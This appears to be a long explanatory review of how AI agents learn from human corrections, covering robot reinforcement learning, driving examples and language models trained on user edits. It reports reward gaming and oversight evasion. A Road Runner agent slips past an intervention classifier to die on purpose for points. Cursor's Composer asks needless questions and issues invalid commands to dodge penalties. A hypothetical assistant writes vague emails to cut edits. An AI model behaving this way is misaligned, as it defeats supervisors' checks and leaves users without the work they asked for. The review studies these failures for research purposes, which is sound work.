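In 30,400 data points from small artificial environments with random rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found such a rise and fall 19.3 per cent of the time. Driving rewards are not chosen at random, so this figure does not estimate how often it happens in driving. They also propose a rule for stopping in time. The designer guesses the largest angle θ between the proxy and the intended reward, treating both as directions on the map. Training stops once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's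 direction. In the example, the real angle is 24 degrees and the threshold is about 3.2 points per unit of distance. The first stage gains 7.9 and the second only 0.11, so the rule stops training between them, when the car no longer waits but does not yet squeeze past.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every such fall when the angle was known, but stopping early also reduced the reward by 10 to 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment. If the angle is too small, the protection can fail completely.

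The correlation between the two rewards is not a safer guide. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues prove relies on the correlation under the base policy, which here is the prior. That correlation is fairly high, at 0.56, mostly because both rewards are higher for any kind of pass than for waiting. If the driver also objected to waiting, only the passes at 1.1 and 1.5 metres would remain, and between those the correlation is −1. Interventions that settle the main task therefore remove the cases in which the proxy was right.

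The usual test for reward hacking would not reveal the problem either. Liu and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when an agent trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The agent that always passes at 1.1 metres earns 5.8 points and the prior earned 4.8, so by this definition the agent is not reward hacking.

A proxy reward can also lead the agent to gaps in supervision that the supervisor doesn't know about. In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a classifier trained on human interventions blocked forbidden actions while the agent learned from the game's score. In Pong, the score gave the agent no reason to enter the forbidden zone, and even an agent previously rewarded for going there could not get past the classifier. In Road Runner, the agent was not supposed to die on the first level, but dying at the right moment let it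 repeat part of that level, which earned more points than playing the harder second level.

An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier probably failed because that position was unlike its training examples. An agent that only avoided interventions would have had no reason to look for a gap in the classifier, and one that stayed close to a sensible prior would rarely have tried this route. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the classifier, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

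## Robots whose best action differs from the human's correction

In Road Runner, the reward led the agent to a trick its supervisors had not foreseen. A reward can also lead an agent to a better way of doing the task than its supervisor's, and research on robot arms has mostly pursued this possibility. Many recent systems build on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

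A HIL-SERL robot gets a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 until then. A classifier decides from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. To train the classifier, the operator spends about five minutes collecting 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times and supervises while the robot practises, taking over with a 3D mouse when necessary. One replay buffer holds everything that happens during practice and another holds only human actions, so corrections go into both. The off-policy algorithm draws each batch equally from the two buffers.

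| Task | Training time | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, imitation | Time taken, HIL-SERL | Time taken, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% | 4.8 s | 8.3 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 100% | 41% | 8.8 s | 20.3 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 100% | 2% | 7.2 s | 9.1 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 100% | 46% | 3.8 s | 3.9 s |
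| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 100% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

Each success rate comes from 100 attempts. For most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, trained with the same number of episodes as the reinforcement learning method and a similar number of interventions. In the last two, interventions were impractical, so the imitation method copied 200 and 50 demonstrations respectively. Corrections were essential for some of the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the reinforcement learning robot never assembled the dashboard and inserted the memory card in only 48 per cent of attempts.

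### What a reward for finishing leaves open

This reward depends on how the robot moves only where that affects success or speed. Pressing too hard on the memory card can tilt it in the gripper and make the attempt fail, so the robot learns not to do that. But a robot that scrapes the card along the slot and still seats it earns the same 1 point as one that inserts it gently.

Speed matters because of discounting. If γ is 0.99 and the robot takes ten steps a second, a success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.62 at the start and a success after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.43. Under this reward, an operator who takes longer in order to be gentle performs worse.

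As with the stored drive past the cyclist, adding corrections to the replay buffer doesn't close this gap. The corrections show the robot how to succeed from awkward positions, and Q-learning then favours whatever leads to success soonest. Where the designers cared about a detail, they added it to the reward by hand. For example, in the grasping tasks, a small penalty for each gripper action discourages the robot from opening and closing the gripper needlessly.

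There is some evidence that the robots were not especially rough. A computer started up normally after the robot fitted the parts to its motherboard. The operator also intervened less and less, and eventually not at all in the tasks with published training curves, even though the robot had become faster than the people it learned from. But the operator's aim was to get the task done, so they may have tolerated a scraped slot.

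### How good the corrections were

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of such corrections. Eight experienced robot teleoperators supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

To judge these steps, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task, along with its Q-values, using a reward for success alone. With such a reward, an action that leads to the goal in n steps has a value proportional to γⁿ, so the logarithm of the value reveals n. They scored each human action by the ratio

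n(s, a) / n(s, a*),

where a* is the reference policy's action. Suppose the reference policy needs 50 steps from some state. With γ = 0.99, its action is worth 0.61. If the human's action is worth only 0.20, that corresponds to 158 steps and a ratio of 3.16.

That was the average for corrections. Demonstrations averaged 1.91, and the reference policy scores 1 by definition. Corrections were worse than demonstrations for every participant. In a separate measure of progress, 83 per cent of the stretches under human control moved towards the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and 30 per cent moved away from the goal. Still, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

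An average of 3.16 is surprisingly high for single actions. The Q-value is defined with the reference policy taking over after one step, so a small movement in the wrong direction should take only a few steps to undo. The average may come largely from states near the goal, where needing three steps instead of one gives a ratio of 3. The network's estimates may also be too low for actions that the reference policy rarely took. It is therefore more believable that corrections rank below demonstrations than that the gap is exactly this large.

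Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the corrections with the trained robot's actions in the same states. The robot chose different actions, with values at least as high as those of the human's actions. Since both the people and the robot succeeded roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the time, the researchers think the two had often found different solutions. For instance, an object might be equally easy to grasp from the left or the right. A person who redirects the robot from the left to the right is then teaching it a second method while it is still learning the first.

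People took over mainly when the robot had stopped making progress. The value of the robot's latest action was about the same whether or not they intervened, which contradicts RLIF's model, in which people intervene in response to individual bad actions. A rule based on progress over the last few steps predicted takeovers better, though still poorly. It identified 61 per cent of them, and only 17.5 per cent of the takeovers it predicted occurred. Participants were supposed to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain why takeovers followed stalled progress. Supervisors with this role have no reason to interrupt a robot that finishes quickly but roughly, so their corrections may contain little information about fine details.

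### Whether a low value means a bad correction

The Q-values in this study measure how soon the robot succeeds, so they can't distinguish a clumsy correction from a careful one. Suppose a robot carries a full cup of coffee to a table in 50 steps and spills some, while a person takes 100 steps and keeps the cup level. If the reward depends only on the cup arriving, the person's way of carrying it gets a ratio of 2 and looks like an error.

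Clumsiness probably explains most of the results, because the tasks were simple and had few details for anyone to care about. People also had as much reason to be careful in demonstrations as in corrections, so care can't easily explain the difference between 1.91 and 3.16. That difference more likely arises because an operator who takes over has to start from whatever position the robot is in. Care could still explain some of the 1.91.

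The choice between grasps is harder to interpret. If the robot will later hand the object, say a mug, to someone, where it grips the mug determines whether the handle is free. The reward would then give two grasps the same score even though the person prefers one. To test for such a preference, researchers could show people both movements and ask which they would choose, or check whether people still interrupt the trained policy when told to consider how the robot does the task as well as whether it succeeds.

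RLIF tolerated poor experts in simulation, but this is an advantage only if the experts are poor by the standard that matters, because a method that learns to ignore slow corrections will also ignore a person who is slow for a good reason.

### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

A correction can also mislead the agent about the steps before it. Suppose a robot pushes a plug against the edge of a socket for 10 steps, and the operator then takes over and inserts it in 20. With γ = 0.99, the success is worth 0.82 at the takeover. If Q-learning passes that value back, the start of the pushing is worth 0.74, so the robot has little reason to avoid the mistake. Luo and colleagues advise HIL-SERL's operators to avoid repeated long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, because these inflate the Q-values.

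A high value is correct if the robot has learned to recover from the mistake by itself, because the mistake then loses only a little time under this reward. The value is wrong if only the human can recover, and misleading if the mistake does harm that the reward omits, such as scratching the socket.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, repair the values with a method called PACT. They first train a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. When a rescued attempt succeeds, the program looks for a stretch before the takeover in which this estimate fell. It then compares two Q-values at the takeover and calculates

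max(Q(s, a_agent) − Q(s, a_human), 0).

If the agent's rejected action has a value of 0.80 and the human's has 0.70, the program subtracts up to 0.10 from the target values for the steps in the bad stretch. It subtracts the most near the end of the stretch, where the mistake is clearest. Another loss moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the rejected one.

PACT raised the average success rate on five real tasks from HIL-SERL's 58.0 per cent to 82.5 per cent. But it finds only mistakes that look like lost progress. A robot that forces a plug in at an angle makes steady progress, so PACT finds no bad stretch and leaves the Q-values unchanged. It also subtracts nothing if the human's action already has the higher Q-value, even if both values are too high.

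*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fix that doesn't depend on progress. It trains a separate set of Q-values mainly on successful human experience, which gives a reference action for each state and an estimate of that action's value. One loss penalizes the agent's own Q-value for the reference action if it falls below that estimate. After each takeover, another loss ranks up to ten of the robot's preceding actions below the reference action by a fixed margin, much as ICoPro does with the labeller's action. A movement that a person interrupts for being too rough therefore loses value even if it was bringing the robot closer to success.

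This robot takes ten actions per second, so if reactions vary as much as those Zhang and colleagues measured for GAINS, the loss could easily fall on harmless actions. Even so, ReF-HIL reached a 90 per cent success rate on five real tasks within 18 to 63 minutes of training. Removing the parts that adjust the values reduced success at routing a two-branched cable from 95 to 47 per cent.

The size of any improvement over HIL-SERL depends heavily on the set-up. HIL-SERL's average success rate was 100 per cent in its developers' experiments, 84 per cent in those of *UniIntervene++*, 58 per cent in PACT's and 5 per cent in ReF-HIL's. The robots, tasks and training times differed, so comparisons with HIL-SERL need some caution.

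Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their measurements, risks a similar problem because it adds a bonus of 0.025 to every step that a human controls. The bonus is meant to make the robot explore what people do. If ordinary Q-learning passed this bonus back to earlier steps, the robot would learn to value the situations that make people take over. Q-OIL therefore keeps two sets of Q-values. The first uses only the task reward. The second, which trains the policy, adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first set.

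Q-OIL succeeded in 50 per cent of trials on a task in which two arms had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, while the same method without the bonus never succeeded. Like λ, the bonus determines how much task reward the robot will give up to follow the human. When success is worth about 0.6, each step of delay reduces that value by 0.006, so the full bonus makes up for a human action that takes about four steps longer. As people intervene less, steps with a bonus become rarer in the training data, and the task reward has more influence on what the robot learns. Teegavarapu and colleagues count this as a strength, because poor corrections leave no lasting bias. But if the reward omits a detail that the human taught, the robot may forget it unless the supervisor keeps intervening.

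### Where to follow the human and how closely

Other methods vary the influence of the correction. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, make it depend on the state. At a takeover, a loss pulls the robot's action towards the human's and away from the rejected one. A second network, the gate, multiplies this loss by a weight between 0 and 1. In states where people intervened, training moves the weight towards

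σ(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_agent)),

where a_agent is what the robot would do now and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In states where the robot acted without interruption, training moves the weight towards 0.

If the Q-values stay between 0 and 1, as the success reward suggests, the target can vary only from 0.27 to 0.73. Suppose a person presses a bell from above, which takes ten steps longer than the robot's approach from the side. If the robot's approach is worth 0.80, the human's is worth 0.72, and the target is 0.48 instead of 0.50. The proxy reward therefore hardly reduces the influence of a slow but careful correction, or of a bad one.

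Tests on a real bell suggest that the gate helps mainly by switching off the human's influence where nobody intervenes. With a constant weight of 0.5, the robot succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts. With a gate whose target in the intervention states was set to 0.5, ignoring the Q-values, it succeeded every time. The full method also succeeded every time, but took 2.4 seconds instead of 3.0. On a harder task, pushing a ball, OHP-RL succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts and the best competing method in 46 per cent.

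OHP-RL also worked fairly well with vague corrections. When operators only moved the robot away from danger, without helping it towards the goal, OHP-RL's success rate at moving a sandbag fell from 68 to 52 per cent. The success rate of SiLRI, which imitates the corrections more directly, fell from 66 to 30 per cent.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, let the consistency of the corrections decide. Their robot starts with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A smaller network learns to predict how a person would correct each proposed movement, and how much such corrections vary in each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint. Training then limits the average over the dimensions of

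(a_i − h_i)² / σ_i²,

where a_i is the robot's action in dimension i, h_i is the predicted correction and σ_i is its predicted spread. In the task of plugging in a phone charger, the spread differed by a factor of about three between joints. The same departure from the human therefore counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the least consistent one.

This could work well in the cyclist example. If drivers' corrections vary by 0.1 metres in clearance and by 2 metres per second in speed, passing 0.3 metres closer than the human counts as much as driving 6 metres per second faster. The car would keep its distance and choose its own speed. But people's consistency doesn't always reflect how much something matters. A driver who never leaves less than 1.5 metres and often leaves 2.5 has a large spread, which loosens the limit in both directions, including towards the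 cyclist. The car would also copy most strictly the mistakes that people make every time, while random mistakes, which did little harm in Atari, would have little influence here too.

BEE succeeded in 91.2 per cent of trials on average across three real tasks and a simulated one. RLT, which starts from the same kind of model but doesn't estimate how consistent the corrections are, reached 57.5 per cent. When the researchers replaced the separate limits with a single one for each state, BEE did as well with the charger but much worse at hanging up a bag of snacks.

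ReF-HIL uses a different kind of limit, called a Human Action Fence. A network scores how close an action is to what people have done in that state, and an action is inside the fence if it scores at least 90 per cent as high as the reference action. Inside the fence, the agent follows its Q-values with no penalty for differing from the human. Outside it, an action's value falls with its squared distance from the reference action.

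Suppose the score for passing a cyclist is a bell curve centred on 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the permitted range extends down to about 1.32 metres, an agent whose reward slightly favours the straighter line will pass at that distance. It learns the passing distance to within the width of the permitted range, however much reward it could gain by going closer. When the researchers added an imitation penalty inside the permitted range, success at cable routing after 70 minutes was 45 per cent instead of 90, though they trained each version only once.

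Corrections are hardest to use when the operator struggles to give them. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that copies the movements of an operator's whole body and hands. After a takeover, even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hands back while getting used to the robot's position. The policy trained with HG-DAgger learned this hesitation and did worse than the starting policy on both test tasks.

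ROVE separates the period when the operator is adapting from the recovery that follows. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point, and the end of the adaptation period carries a penalty of 500, the same as a failed attempt. This larger penalty assigns low values to both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling, even when the rescue succeeds. ROVE then estimates the value of each state optimistically, weighting the squared error by τ when the estimate is below an observed outcome and by 1 − τ when it is above.

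Suppose half of all recoveries from some state take 100 steps and half take 300. The average is −200, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate is −120. A recovery that takes 180 steps is better than average but worse than this optimistic estimate. The robot therefore learns to distinguish the human's best behaviour from the merely adequate. Over three rounds of practice and correction, success at wiping a whiteboard rose from 45 to 80 per cent, and at putting bread in a toaster from 57 to 87 per cent. But quality is measured only by the number of steps, so an operator who lowers the bread slowly to avoid tearing it gets the same low score as one who hesitates.

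GAINS deals with supervisors who are inconsistent about when they intervene, rather than about which actions they take. Suppose a fast movement earns 10 points, or 6 if the supervisor intervenes, which happens 40 per cent of the time, and a gentle movement always earns 8. The fast movement has the higher average, 8.4, but it averages only 7.7 over the worst 70 per cent of outcomes, so a robot trained with GAINS chooses the gentle one. A supervisor can therefore change what the robot does by objecting to fast movements only some of the time.

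In the simulated tests of GAINS, people decided when to intervene and trained programs supplied the corrective actions, so people contributed only the timing. With GAINS, the robot succeeded at arranging boxes in 94 per cent of trials, far more often than with RLIF. It had more safety violations in training when the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions.

### Movements that success rates don't describe

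The bell task is the clearest case in these experiments of a person teaching a robot how to move. The robot should come down on the bell from above, because an approach from the side can tip it over. HIL-SERL and OHP-RL had nearly the same success rate, at 98 and 100 per cent. But in the paths that Mo and colleagues plotted, a robot trained without the preference loss moved sideways close to the button, while OHP-RL's robot came down from above. A reward for pressing the bell barely reflects this kind of detail. The plots are only an illustration, however, with no count of how often each robot approached from the side.

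Zhao and colleagues similarly report that BEE's robot moved smoothly and in a human-like way from its first episodes, while RLT's jittered. They don't measure the smoothness. BEE also keeps the robot close to the pretrained model's proposals, which may explain some of the smoothness, although RLT does this too.

Most of the other results concern success, speed and how often people had to help. HIL-SERL and GAINS both produced robots that finished faster than people did, and both present this as an improvement. In a factory it usually is, if the faster movement doesn't wear out the parts.

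The gear assembly task in ReF-HIL shows why that proviso matters. The robot had to fit a gear's shaft into a hole and mesh its teeth with those of another gear. Removing the fence raised success from 95 to 100 per cent and halved the completion time. Luo and colleagues conclude that the fence can restrict improvement, particularly when the human corrections are inconsistent. But if the operators were moving slowly to protect the teeth, the fence was preserving a detail that the reward left out. The policy received force and torque readings from the robot, so the researchers could have compared how hard the gears met with and without the fence, but they report only success and time.

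## Edits that users make to text written by a language model

When a user edits a language model's draft, the draft is the agent's action and the edited version is the human's. The user can take their time over the corrections and usually needs the corrected text anyway, whereas a robot's supervisor has to correct the robot while it moves.

Suppose Tom invites Ana to a meeting, and her assistant drafts this reply:

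"Dear Tom, I am writing to confirm that I can attend the meeting on Friday. Kind regards, Ana"

Ana changes it to:

"Hi Tom, I can attend the meeting on Friday. Ana"

The usual measure of such a change is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Ana replaces "Dear" with "Hi" and deletes "I am writing to confirm that" and "Kind regards". Counted in words, the distance is 1 + 6 + 2 = 9, half the length of the 18-word draft.

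If Ana had been busy on Friday, she could have changed "can" to "cannot" and left the rest alone. The edit distance would then be only 1, even though the draft gave Tom the wrong answer. Minimising edit distance alone would therefore favour eight wrong answers over one stiff email.

### A written description of what the user prefers

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework, PRELUDE, in which a writing assistant tries to keep edit distance low over a long series of requests. The assistant writes down what the user seems to prefer and adds this description to later prompts, while the model itself stays the same. Retraining a model for every user would be expensive and could invalidate its safety testing. The user can also read the description and correct it.

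For each request, the CIPHER algorithm looks up the most similar earlier requests. The language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description and writes a draft that follows it. The user then edits the draft. If the edit distance exceeds a tolerance δ, CIPHER prompts the model to infer a preference that would explain the changes, and stores the result. Otherwise, it assumes the description it just used was right and stores that.

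From Ana's first edit, CIPHER might infer "informal, brief, no formal closing" and apply this to her next email to a colleague. Like a residual reward, this description captures the reason for a correction, so it can apply to a text with different words. It also doesn't require the designer to list features in advance. But CIPHER ignores the change from "can" to "cannot" if δ is 1 or more, and might infer that Ana likes to decline meetings if δ is lower.

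Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the simulated user. The user had a different preference for each type of document, and the assistant had to work out which applied. For example, the user preferred bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. GPT-4 changed every draft when asked to edit directly, so the researchers had it first check whether the draft already met the preference. The table gives the total edit distance in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

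| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, from the first few edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, using five similar requests | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails, but the model did much better when given the true preference. Some of CIPHER's descriptions of preferences confused one type of document with another. For abstracts of scientific papers, it correctly learned to use emojis but also added bullet points, which the user wanted only for Wikipedia pages. When three people edited summaries to fit given preferences, they left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 per cent of those written with the true preference.

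### Three ways to learn from the same edit

Later researchers have mostly trained the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. Let x be the request, y the draft and y′ the edited version.

The simplest way to learn from a user's edits is imitation, which raises the probability π(y′ | x) that the model writes the edited version y′. This works well if the edited version is close to what the user ideally wants.

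A user may improve a draft only partly, though. A preference method therefore assumes only that y′ is better than y. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

−log σ(β log(π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))),

where π₀ is the model that wrote the drafts. Apart from π₀, this is the loss that Cai and colleagues applied to takeovers in driving.

The designer can also train the language model to reduce edit distance. The designer fits a second model to predict how much editing a draft will need, then uses reinforcement learning to reduce the predicted edit distance, with a KL penalty for moving away from π₀. This assumes that edit distance measures what matters to the user, and that the predictions stay accurate for new kinds of draft.

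Ana's email shows how differently the three treat the same behaviour:

| What Ana does | Imitation | Preference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "can" to "cannot" | Makes the new email more likely | Favours the new email over the draft | 1 |
| Changes nine words of style | Makes the new email more likely | Favours the new email over the draft | 9 |
| Sends the draft unchanged | Makes the draft more likely | No effect | 0 |

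Imitation and preference learning work better on the one-word reversal. The two versions are identical up to "cannot", so in DPO the terms for the earlier words cancel and training concentrates on the changed word. Neither method weights a wrong answer more heavily than a stiff greeting, but neither gives it only a ninth of the weight.

Misra and colleagues prove that how thoroughly people edit limits what a model can learn by imitating the edited texts. If the user turns any given draft into the ideal text with probability at least γ, the edited texts differ from ideal behaviour by at most 1 − γ times as much as the drafts do. Up to a fifth of the original difference remains if γ is 0.8, and up to nine tenths if γ is 0.1. Collecting more edits of the same drafts doesn't reduce this difference, but asking people to edit the improved model's drafts does.

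DPO has no such limit, but its guarantee requires people to edit consistently. If the ideal policy would write text B three times as often as text A, a user must be three times as likely to change A into B as B into A. The drafts must also vary enough to show which of the model's possible texts are better. The cost method suits cases where the amount of editing depends on the text in a simple way.

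To test this, Misra and colleagues reused the tasks from PRELUDE with two simulated users. A strong user edited each draft to meet all the preferences for that type of document, while a weak user acted on only some of them each time. They trained a small Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, and always tested it with the strong user. The figures are edit distances divided by the length of the draft, so they exceed 1 when the user has to add a lot.

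| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

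Imitation learned almost nothing about summaries from the weak user's edits, as the theory predicts. DPO did better there, but with the strong user's edits it made the summaries worse than no training. Adding the two losses worked very well for summaries but badly for emails edited by the weak user. The last method tracks how much editing each trained model's drafts need during use, and increasingly relies on the model that needs the least. It was never more than 0.09 behind the best result in any column. Misra and colleagues did not run the cost method, because the version they analysed is too hard to compute, so the experiment compares only two of the three.

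Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a model on people's corrections of machine translations. From English to Russian, training the model to imitate the corrections raised an automatic quality score from 65.1 to 93.6, while preference training alone reached only 72.9. Preference training may have done worse because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text, and a preference loss can rank the correction above the draft while leaving both very unlikely. Imitation followed by a combination of the two losses reached 94.8, slightly above the human corrections' 93.8. It seems that imitation taught the model the main task and the preferences then refined its translations.

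### Corrections that the model should not copy

Suppose Ana wrote "cannot" because of a dentist's appointment that her assistant had no information about. Nothing in the request explains the change, so a model trained to imitate it learns to decline some meetings for no reason.

When clinicians edit notes that a model has drafted from recorded consultations, they often add information the model didn't have, which may come from a test result or a conversation with a colleague. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 45 per cent of the edited notes from one commercial product contain at least one change that the model's input didn't support.

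Those notes are private, so the researchers simulated edits for a public set of hospital records. GPT-5.5 revised summaries by three small models to match the content and style of what clinicians had written. Imitating the revised summaries made the models cover more of what clinicians consider important, but also invent more. For one model, Qwen, the overlap with the clinicians' medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its rating for factual accuracy fell from 3.4 to 1.9 out of 5.

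Jeong and colleagues then split each revision into single-purpose edits and had GPT-5.5 undo the clinical ones that the patient's earlier notes didn't support. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained on filtered edits did better, and they judged its summary at least as well supported as the original model's in nine cases.

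A second filter removed edits that reflected personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points. It was much less reliable than the first. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. Whether such edits are noise also depends on who uses the model. A hospital-wide model should probably ignore one doctor's preference for bullet points, but CIPHER is designed to learn such preferences.

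An edit can also become a bad target when the model improves. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a stronger model on editors' corrections of translations by Amazon's older systems. The new model's translations were already better overall than the corrected ones, because the editors had kept much of the old wording. But the corrected translations still had a better style, which was worth learning.

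Their method, StalePO, makes both the old draft and its correction less likely, but tends to lower the draft more. It also penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less likely, and limits how much the probabilities of individual words change. The model can then learn the direction of the edit without copying its result. From English to Hindi, the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks changed as follows:

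| Training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Imitation | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| StalePO without the limit on individual words | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 |

Professional translators confirmed the last result on a smaller sample, with a gain of 13.8 points. The paper describes all three parts of the method as necessary, though two of them already achieved half the gain. The improvement was mainly in style and fluency, but the share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points (3.5 according to the translators). For Turkish, where the researchers did not select corrections for style, the overall gain was 4.6 points.

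Dhaipule and colleagues did not score the new model by its edit distance from the old corrections, because a more conversational translation can be better and still share fewer words with the correction. Edit distance is therefore more meaningful when a user edits the model's current draft.

### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a program for writing code, gets such feedback within hours. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

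0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above a quarter. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of possible jumps to other parts of the code.

Training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The calculation for this is valid only for actions that the current model chose, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions to its users. Collecting the data for the next update takes one and a half to two hours.

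The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of use, people accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model evidently learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a fine detail of good assistance. The figures don't show whether the accepted code was better.

### Drafts that nobody changes

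Users also accept drafts that contain errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, the doctors submitted 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

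Imitation treats each of those faulty replies as an example to copy, and the cost method gives each one a perfect score. A preference method is safer because it learns nothing from them. But no method that relies on edits can remove a kind of error that doctors never notice.

A model can also learn to write drafts that give users little reason to edit. Suppose Ana is free for 70 per cent of the meetings she is invited to, and the assistant can't see her calendar. If it always accepts, she has to change ten words in 30 per cent of the replies, an average of 3 words per reply. If it instead writes "Thanks for the invitation, I'll let you know," she sends this unchanged 80 per cent of the time and otherwise changes ten words, an average of 2 per reply. The vague reply needs less editing, but it usually leaves Tom without an answer.

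The assistant would give definite answers if the reward for doing so were worth more than one word of editing. But if Ana is in a hurry and corrects only half of the wrong acceptances, she edits an average of just 1.5 words when the assistant always accepts. The assistant then gives definite answers without any extra reward, and 15 per cent of its replies promise that she will attend meetings she can't go to.

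Developers of coding assistants have had similar problems. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub warns that focusing on the acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore also measures how many suggested characters users accept and keep. During reinforcement learning, an early version of the model produced overlong suggestions padded with comments, so the developers added a penalty for unnecessary comments. The released model increased accepted and retained characters by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent.

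In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a case closer to Ana's vague email. Cursor trains Composer, its larger coding agent, on users' responses, and part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes to the code. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Like the lunar lander that never landed, it avoided bad feedback by not doing the task. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave the agent a reason to stop asking. The developers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

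Composer's developers also found that it had begun to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The training program discarded those attempts, so they never received a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting them as failures.

Checking what happens to the text later can reveal some hasty acceptances. A programmer who accepts a faulty function may delete it an hour later, when a test fails. In a trial with users, training on their responses increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. Ana can't take back an email she has sent, so the correction may come from Tom, in a message that her assistant never connects with the draft.

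The simulated users in the experiments by Gao and Misra can't reveal most of these problems. Gao's user checks every draft against the hidden preference and never sends a poor one to save time. It checks only for that preference, so a summary in the right style may pass even if its facts are wrong.
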